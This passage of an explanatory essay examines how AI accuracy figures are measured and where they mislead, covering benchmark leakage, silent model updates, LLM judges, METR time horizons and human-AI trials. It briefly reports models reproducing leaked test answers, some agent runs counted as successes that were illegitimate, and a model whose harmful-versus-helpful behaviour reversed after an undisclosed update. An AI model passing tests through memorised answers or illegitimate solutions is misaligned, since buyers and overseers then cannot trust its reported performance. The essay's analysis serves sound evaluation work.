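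Stable rankings turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models and found that when accuracy after a shift was plotted against accuracy before it, the models often fell almost perfectly on a line. On three re-created or related versions of one image benchmark, the line explained over 99% of the variation between models after the percentages were rescaled. The two accuracies were not equal, however, so the finding is more useful to a hospital choosing between two tools than to one that wants to know how often its chosen tool will be right.

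Even the ranking of models can fail to hold when the inputs change. One of the exceptions involved detecting tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, where the staining and imaging differed. Models that scored 95% on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports an exception for text, when the link between a text's source and its label changes. A classifier's original accuracy on the group it served worst did not reliably predict its accuracy on that group after the shift. The size of the shift was a strong predictor, which suggests that a deployer should at least find out how much its own cases differ from the original data.

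In medicine, testing a product on patients from outside its development is called external validation. The best-known AI example tested a model that Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital records software, sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic had reported an area under the ROC curve between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, reported 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations.

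The definition of sepsis changed along with the patients. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores that came after treatment had begun. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about the definition and timing of sepsis. Much of the gap may therefore have come from a change in what counted as a correct prediction, which reweighting the patients could not fix. Across external validations of this first version, results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

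### Leaked questions and silent updates

A language model may have seen the test questions during training, which is another way a test can differ from real use. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that had become a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model tested could reproduce the original human fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for some tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but has since estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

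*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. Each model received a few solved examples and one question, then continued the text. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other questions from the same tests, with their answers and, in one case, the original typo. On one coding test, it reproduced 96% of the problems with their reference solutions. Its average over 20 benchmarks was 85.2, the highest of the four. Counting every leaked question as wrong lowered that average to 68.6, the lowest. This correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those questions anyway, but it lowered the average of DeepSeek's model by only 1.5 points.

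The paper also tested finished products on 89 coding tasks, with and without small changes to the requirements or starting code. With the changes, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changed tasks may have been somewhat harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. The result is unwelcome for a buyer either way, because real work involves many small changes.

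*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much leaked answers raise a model's score by leaking them on purpose. Singh wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four options and no way to work out the right one from the task alone. One copy of each model was trained on the answers to half the tasks and a second copy on the answers to the rest, so for every task one copy had seen the answer and the other hadn't. Across two models and two kinds of task, seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Most of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks, so paraphrasing a leaked test does not undo the leak. But each answer appeared in training dozens of times, and the size of the gain varied between models, so these numbers can't be used as a standard amount to subtract from scores on leaked benchmarks.

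If the software firm chose its language model from a public ranking, it may have bought a good memory for that ranking's questions.

A model can also change while the inputs stay the same. Many companies use a model hosted online by a provider, which can replace the model without changing its name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 such services from ten providers over more than four months. The checks compared the probabilities each model gave to a single word or word fragment, and pointed to 37 undisclosed changes at seven providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and which customers might expect to stay fixed. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, and two replied that they could not share details. A change in these probabilities may have little effect on accuracy, but a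 customer can't know that without testing again.

Some changes have been large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. This matters for a declared figure because, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out, the model in the compliance documents may not be the model that customers receive. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies building on hosted models treat each update as a controlled change to their software. The screening firm could do this by rerunning its 2,000 applications after each update, provided it finds out about the update.

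### Does a fixed purpose give the model an accuracy?

Every calculation so far has needed a deployment distribution, which is the share of a product's work that each kind of task makes up. The product's overall accuracy is the sum of d × a over all kinds of task, where d is the share of work of that kind and a is the product's accuracy on it. A general-purpose model has an accuracy for each kind of task, at least where answers are right or wrong, but it has no shares of its own because its customers decide what to use it for. If a model is 95% accurate at sorting invoices and 60% accurate at screening nurses, a developer could truthfully declare any overall accuracy from 60% to 95%, depending on the assumed mix of the two tasks. A benchmark average has the same problem, because its designers chose a mix that may not match any customer's.

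Progress on one task also does not reliably indicate progress on similar tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) examined models that developers had tuned for one coding benchmark and models tuned for other specific coding tasks. The models improved strongly on the tasks they were tuned for, but their results on other coding tasks were consistent with no improvement overall, and some got worse. If a score does not carry over from one kind of programming to another, it is weak evidence of how a model will perform on job applications.

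A defender of single figures can reply that nobody should declare the accuracy of the bare model. The AI Act ties accuracy to a system's intended purpose, and the FTC judged Workado's claim against its product's intended purpose. Once the software firm sells its tool only for screening job applications, the applications its customers will put through it form a definite population. That much is correct, and the firm could estimate the tool's average accuracy over that population.

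The average may still be of little use to the hospital. Suppose the firm's customers are office employers with 9,000 applications a month, on which the tool scores 91.5%. A group of hospitals then signs up, adding 3,000 applications a month, on which the tool scores 77.5%. The firm's overall accuracy drops to 88%, although the tool has not changed and no customer gets 88% accuracy. If a large bank signed up the next month, the figure would rise again.

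The firm could narrow the purpose to, say, screening applicants for nursing jobs at German hospitals. That would remove much of the variation, but Epic's second sepsis model shows how much can remain. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The model had the same purpose at every site, the researchers applied one definition of sepsis, and each site had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The area under the curve still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. With each site's threshold set to catch that share, 13% to 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

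Differences in how common sepsis was do not explain this spread. At the Michigan site, 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis and 13% of alerts were correct. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% had sepsis. Reweighting Michigan's results for that lower rate predicts that about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts were correct, but the actual figure was 20%. A reweighted figure from the German office jobs could be just as far off for the hospital, in either direction. Applicants may also start writing differently once they know about the tool.

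Wong and colleagues advise hospitals that install the sepsis model to validate it locally. The hospital with the screening tool could do the same by having its recruiters judge 200 past applications without seeing the tool's recommendations. If the tool agreed with them on 80%, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points, even if the cases were independent. That is much wider than the firm's margin, but the figure would describe the hospital's own applicants.

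## What does accuracy mean when a task has no single right answer?

The hospital's recruiters can check the tool's recommendations because each one is a yes or a no. Suppose the tool also writes a half-page summary of every application. Two good summaries of the same application may not share a single sentence, so nobody can mark them against an answer key. The firm can still declare an error rate, but it must first decide what to count (claims, sentences, whole summaries or completed tasks), what makes one wrong, which errors are serious, and who judges. Each decision can change the figure severalfold, even if the summaries stay the same.

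### Counting errors in clinical notes

Some doctors now use language models to write up their consultations, and Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, measured how often these notes contain errors. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. A sentence in a note counted as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a clinically relevant sentence in a transcript counted as an omission if the note left it out. Either kind of error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

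| Error | Number | Share of sentences | Average per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences | 0.42 |
| Major hallucinations | 84 | 0.65% of 12,999 note sentences | 0.19 |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences | 3.80 |
| Major omissions | 286 | 0.58% of 49,590 transcript sentences | 0.64 |

The 1.47% hallucination rate is per sentence, but a doctor signs a whole note. If every sentence had the same independent chance of being hallucinated, 36% of notes with 30 sentences, about the average length here, would contain at least one hallucination (1 − 0.9853³⁰), and about 18% would contain a major one. In practice errors probably cluster, since one error about the point of a consultation may make several sentences wrong. The 191 hallucinated sentences would then be in fewer notes. If each were in a different note, they would affect 191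 of the 450 notes, or 42%, which is the maximum possible.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Major hallucinations were slightly more common than major omissions as a share of sentences, but major omissions were more than three times as common per note. The shares are misleading because transcripts are nearly four times as long as notes and presumably include a lot of small talk that no note should contain. A company could truthfully advertise an omission rate of 3.45% without disclosing that this means almost four omissions per note.

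A sentence can also be too large a unit to score. If the screening tool writes "She qualified in Manila in 2015 and holds a German nursing licence", the sentence contains three claims, about the place, the year and the licence. If only the licence is invented, the tool is wrong on its one sentence but on only one of its three claims. Counting claims gives the tool credit for the correct place and year, although the hospital may care only about the licence.

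The 1.47% is also an average over 18 configurations, most of which nobody would sell. One experiment, which had the model extract facts from the transcript before writing, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, 25 of them major. Another, with a more detailed prompt about style and layout, produced only one major hallucination. A provider should declare the rate for the configuration it sells, although 25 notes are far too few to establish a rate as low as the second experiment's.

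Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that notes written by humans contain at least one error and four omissions on average. The models averaged 0.42 errors and 3.80 omissions, so their notes look about as complete as human ones and contain fewer false statements. The comparison is loose because other researchers may have defined errors differently, but it is more useful to a buyer than a percentage of sentences alone.

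### Who decides whether an answer is good

Testers often mark open-ended work with a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A ten-point rubric for the summaries might give two points for stating the applicant's licence correctly, one for years of experience, and so on. An otherwise perfect summary that invents a licence would then score eight, and so would one that leaves out two unimportant details. The firm could avoid scoring them the same by failing any summary with an invented qualification, but customers would need to know the rule to interpret the score.

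Expert judges are slow and expensive, so many testers give the rubric to a language model instead. The judging model's mistakes then affect the declared figure. Suppose 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated, and the judging model flags 90% of those but also 2% of the sound ones. It will flag 0.9 × 1.47% + 0.02 × 98.53%, or 3.3% of all sentences. That is more than twice the true rate, even though the model classifies about 98% of sentences correctly. A judging model that missed half the hallucinations and never flagged a sound sentence would produce a figure of 0.7%.

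The firm can correct for this if experts mark a sample of the same sentences. If s is the share of real errors the judge flags and f is the share of sound sentences it flags, the true rate is (flagged rate − f)/(s − f). In the example, this gives (3.3% − 2%)/(90% − 2%), or about 1.5%. But when errors are rare, a small mistake in estimating f can change the result a lot. If the firm estimated f from its sample as 3% instead of 2%, it would calculate a true rate of 0.3%.

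The judge's mistakes are harder to correct when they favour some people over others, because one pair of values for s and f no longer describes the judge. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that judging models are miscalibrated to different degrees for speakers of different dialects. Many of the hospital's applicants write German or English as a second language, so the firm would have to check its judge on their applications separately. Caban also warns that a judge from the same company as the model under test may share its blind spots.

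Testers usually justify a judge by showing that it agrees with human experts, but the plain percentage of agreement overstates how good the judge is when errors are rare. Two judges who each flag a random 2% of sentences will agree on 0.98² + 0.02², or 96%, of them without having detected anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. If two judges agree on a share P of cases and would agree on a share C by chance, kappa is (P − C)/(1 − C), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha makes the same kind of correction for larger panels, graded scales and missing marks.

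Caban surveyed 55 papers on testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps, and found that 26 reported no statistic of this kind. Caban picked the papers for their prominence and relevance, so the rate may not hold for the whole field, but well-known work often leaves the judge's reliability unmeasured. Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.80 for any scoring used to decide on deployment or support a compliance claim.

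The survey provides a small measurement of how well language models agree with an expert. Caban and three models from different companies independently classified all 55 papers. They agreed well (alpha 0.834) on whether a paper reported a chance-corrected statistic, which they could look up. They agreed much less when they had to judge whether the statistic suited the paper's design, and the share of papers they faulted on this ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%, depending on the rater.

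In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a harder test of models as judges in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Judging whether a summary is fair to an applicant is easier than judging philosophy, but the firm would still need to run its own comparison of a judging model with recruiters before relying on it.

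Some testers avoid judges by using a fixed rule, such as running a program against a set of checks. A fixed rule always scores the same result the same way, but that score can be wrong every time. Caban cites a test of airline bookings in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

### What the score is evidence for

A judge can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The firm's test measures agreement with recruiters at three companies, and the firm may describe this in its brochure as "accuracy in identifying suitable applicants". A larger sample would not show whether the test supports that description, because that is a question of construct validity.

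In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) adapt a method for such questions from psychological testing. They write the reasoning as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M supports an inference I only together with some assumptions A. The narrowest inference, that a model will do equally well on new cases from the same population, is safe if the test was large, properly sampled and free of data leaks. Any broader inference needs further assumptions. For example, scores on the image benchmark ImageNet support the conclusion that computers are getting better at classifying images in general only if we assume that progress on ImageNet carries over to other image problems and that its categories represent the task well.

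Low scores also need careful interpretation. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers competed to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and every model did badly. Some concluded that life outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that this follows only if one can rule out other explanations, such as too few families in the data or important facts that nobody recorded.

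Their procedure has four steps: state the inference, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. For the firm, the inference might be that the tool recognises applicants who would make good employees. One condition is that recruiters' decisions track later performance at work, and the firm has no evidence on that. After the last step, the firm would therefore claim only that the tool agrees with recruiters. The procedure doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, but it makes it harder to go straight from a score to a broad claim.

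Benchmark developers often skip these steps. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks in 2025 and found that only 53.4% had any evidence of construct validity, as Zhu (2026) reports in *One Capability or Many*. Claims based on coding benchmarks can then grow broader than what was tested. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 Python projects, and 46% come from Django. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* describes how the maker of Qwen3-Coder published results on eight coding tests, five of them bug-fixing tests like SWE-bench, and summed them up as "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks". Another company then cited the model's 67% on SWE-bench in a blog post as evidence that Chinese models were winning.

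Tests of agents have more weak points. The tasks may be faulty, as they were in 7 of 10 popular benchmarks in a study that Caban cites. A second language model often plays the customer, and switching to a different one changed agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points. Caban suggests multiplying the validity of each stage. A test that keeps 70% of the signal in its tasks, 80% in its simulated users and 75% in its judging would then keep at most 42% overall. Caban is right that flaws add up, but the formula is more precise than the evidence supports. Caban calls it a heuristic and could not put a number on the judging stage for any of the benchmarks examined.

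### Do benchmarks measure one general ability?

Developers often average many benchmarks into one index, which makes sense if the benchmarks all partly measure the same thing. Factor analysis tests this by looking for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. Psychologists use it to study intelligence tests.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied factor analysis to a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor largely reflected the models' size. Bigger models did better on nearly every benchmark, so leaving size out of the analysis made its effect look like an ability. Kearns built an alternative in which size influences several abilities, the abilities influence the scores, and the scores include some measurement error. It predicted scores on unseen benchmarks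 better than a method that used size and scores but didn't allow for measurement error.

Zhu studied more recent models, whose makers mostly keep their size secret. The data, taken from a leaderboard in July 2026, covered 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, but the main analysis used only the 96 configurations with a score on all 12. Four benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitated paid professional work or similar multi-step tasks. Zhu fixed the hypotheses in advance and asked whether these four measured anything the academic tests missed.

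Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and one factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation they shared. Some of this reflects newer models beating older ones at everything, but the factor's share was still about 60% after Zhu adjusted for release date. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. Using three factors instead of one explained roughly another 4% of the variation in a benchmark's scores (squared error fell by 0.037, with total variance scaled to 1). The advantage disappeared and even reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees. Zhu stresses that the two tests of validity disagree about whether the benchmarks measure more than one thing. For a buyer, the small size of the improvement seems more important,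 because it means one index already predicts most of what the separate scores would.

Aggregate scores are defensible because an average of many tests is less affected by one test's faulty questions or leaked answers, and it lets a firm compare dozens of language models before testing two or three of them on job applications. But averaging reduces only the flaws that differ between tests. If nearly all the tests use tidy questions with checkable answers, the average will be a poor guide to how well a model does untidy work.

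A ranking can also be right when the best model is still not good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that publishes an index built from many benchmarks. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index.

### A number with a unit: METR's time horizon

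Readers can't tell what a model can do from an index score of 150 or an average of 85%. METR has tried to fix this by expressing ability in human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length here measures difficulty, and the model usually works several times faster than the human.

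METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. A model then attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the curve that METR fits for each model:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

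Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how fast success declines as tasks get longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which p is 50%. At that length the equation's left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes.

The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer with one particular two-hour task therefore can't assume that each attempt has a 50% chance of success and that a few more attempts will be enough.

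Few buyers would accept a 50% failure rate. In METR's original paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues found that the horizon was about five times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. On a curve of the form above, that implies a horizon about 200 times shorter at 99%, so a 12-hour horizon at 50% would shrink to under four minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result. The 99% figure here is only an extrapolation, but it shows how much the horizon depends on the success rate used to define it.

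The newest time horizons are long and uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Models had begun to solve nearly all of METR's tasks, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling about every 3.6 months.

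The intervals leave out some of the uncertainty, because the human times are estimates. METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks in the earlier collection and used an expert's estimate instead. METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for this. Random error in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting the humans' failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so METR's evidence about the pace of progress is much stronger than its evidence about how long a task any one model can handle.

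A given increase in the time a task takes humans also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models using a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line, and the curve predicted unseen results better. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

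Automatic marking adds to the doubt about results on long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on review, at least 16% of the runs counted as successes on tasks over eight hours were illegitimate. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that an eight-hour horizon corresponds to what a newcomer to a project, rather than an employee who knows it, could do in a day.

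The size of the gap in real work remains disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. These multiples are rough, because Naam converted a general index into time horizons instead of using direct measurements, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Still, errors in the conversion would have to be very large to explain a factor of 30.

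Even a perfectly accurate time horizon would be the wrong figure for the screening tool. A recruiter might spend five minutes on an application. If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and its success rate falls with task length as in METR's original results, that curve puts its chance of success on a five-minute task above 99%. The firm could not declare that figure for its tool, because the curve comes from software tasks with checkable answers, and none of them involves reading a nurse's application and deciding whether to interview her.

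## Does the score hold once ordinary people use the model?

The firm's 92% describes the tool working alone. At the hospital, a recruiter will read each recommendation and then make her own decision. The hospital therefore needs to know how often she decides correctly with the tool, and whether that is more often than without it.

Neither number follows from the 92%. Suppose a panel of senior recruiters has settled the right decision for every application. The tool gets 92% of them right, and the hospital's recruiter gets 85% right unaided. If she accepts a fraction a of the tool's correct recommendations and overrules a fraction c of its wrong ones, she is right on 0.92a + 0.08c of all applications. If she accepts 98% of the correct recommendations and overrules half of the wrong ones, she scores 94.2%, which is higher than either she or the tool scores alone. If she distrusts the tool,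 accepts only 85% of its correct recommendations and overrules a quarter of the wrong ones, she scores 80.2%. So the same tool could raise her accuracy by about nine points or lower it by about five.

### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured all three quantities for medical advice. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten written scenarios. Participants imagined they were the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

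The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Right action, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation | Relevant condition in the user's answer |
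|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with models, and it named one in a little under half of its responses. The four groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action. Across all of them, 43% of responses gave the right action, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. A seller could truthfully have advertised a model that identifies relevant conditions 95% of the time, even though the people who used it did worse at that task than people without it.

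Part of the loss happened because participants did not give the models all the facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In nine of those, the participant never added any symptoms. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reprints similar messages that two participants sent to GPT-4o describing the same kind of brain haemorrhage. The model suggested that one of them rest in a dark, quiet room. It told the other, who had written of a sudden "worst headache ever", to go to the emergency room.

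Participants also failed to use good advice when they got it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The scoring may exaggerate the fall from 95% to under 34.5%. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, so a model that listed several had more chances to be right than a participant, who listed 1.33 on average. The scores for choosing an action avoid this problem because models and participants both picked one of five options. Those scores fell less, from an average of 56.3% for the models alone to under 44.2% for participants using them.

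Tests without human users would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, while their users scored below 20% in the experiment. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their score on a scenario did not predict how well real people would do on it.

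All three models are now more than two years old, and the participants were reading about invented patients rather than worrying about their own symptoms. Newer models have more medical knowledge, which could help with choosing what to do. But the tested models could already name a relevant condition nearly every time. To improve on that part of the task, a newer model would have to get more facts from its users and explain its answers better.

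### When using the model helps

Doctors ask questions because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and a chatbot can ask them too. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The users described their own symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. A list counted as accurate if its top five included the user's actual diagnosis, and by that measure those four versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. A fixed set of medical-school questions worked about as well as letting the model choose its own.

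The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, although the clinicians could not ask questions of their own. This is good evidence that a better interview recovers some of the information that was lost in the Oxford study. However, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what users decided to do, and a user could still ignore the right diagnosis. They also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

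In other cases, people clearly do better with a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students can describe a case in the terms a model needs and recognise a plausible answer. The rare case also left more room for improvement than the Oxford scenarios, which involved common conditions that a search engine handles fairly well. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the evidence on clinicians as limited and mixed.

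Better decisions may still make little difference to the people they concern. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Half had software that used a language model to check their notes and warn of problems. Experts reviewed the model's advice in 1,000 cases with serious warnings and rated 92% of it definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%.

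Officers with the software wrote better notes and treatment plans. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose officers did not have it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the software, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore does not rule out a modest benefit. If a company had declared only the 92%, a clinic would have learned very little about whether its patients would recover.

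### How reliance changes

A trial usually observes people who are new to the system. As they come to trust it, they may give it harder work and check it less. Suppose again that the tool is right on 95% of routine applications and 60% of unusual ones. At first the recruiter keeps most unusual applications for herself, so they make up 10% of what she gives the tool, and she catches half of its mistakes. The tool is wrong on 8.5% of applications, and 4.25% end in a wrong decision. A year later, the tool hasn't changed, but unusual applications make up 30% of what she gives it and she catches only a fifth of its mistakes. It is now wrong on 15.5% of applications, and 12.4% end in a wrong decision, nearly three times the earlier rate.

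Evidence on how people's reliance develops over time is thin, but a few findings show that some users do little checking. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About 19% of those 63 checked the chatbot's answers against another source, a lower rate than for search engines or health websites. Chatbot users were also less likely to act on the information, with about 48% following the advice, so the low rate of checking doesn't necessarily mean blind trust.

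Users may also be poor at telling which answers need checking. In Oxford, one participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. These results are suggestive at best, because there were only ten lay raters, mostly young women in Europe.

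People also learn which phrasing gets the result they want. A recruiter who likes a candidate can reword the job description until the tool recommends him, and applicants have an even stronger reason to learn which phrasing works.

### When applicants rewrite their CVs

Once applicants know that a language model reads their CVs, they will write for it. The tool then changes the very population on which the firm has to measure its accuracy. Researchers call this performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give traffic forecasts as an example: if an app predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. The central formula is:

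PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Here θ is the deployed model, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arise once it is in use. Risk is the model's average loss on a distribution, which is the error rate if every error counts as one. PR, the performative risk, is then the error rate on the cases the model brings about. The firm's 8% error rate is instead Risk(θ, D(φ)), where φ is whatever selection method the three German companies used when people wrote the old applications.

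The score can also rise without the tool picking better applicants. If recruiters see the tool's recommendation before they decide, some will go along with it, and agreement might climb from 92% to 97%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning (predicting existing cases better) from steering (moving the cases towards the predictions).

Retraining the tool on recent applications is the usual remedy for a changing population. Under certain mathematical conditions, including that the population reacts only mildly to each change in the model, repeated retraining settles on a model that performs best on the data that result from its own use. A different model might still do better on the data that would result from using it instead. A figure that has stopped changing after several rounds of retraining therefore doesn't prove that the tool is good.

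Strategic classification is the special case in which people change their own data to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and alters his data before the Jury applies it if he gains more from acceptance than he loses by making the change. The Jury wants its rule to give the correct answer for his original data. In the paper's example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well and starts admitting on that basis, so parents fill their attics with books nobody reads.

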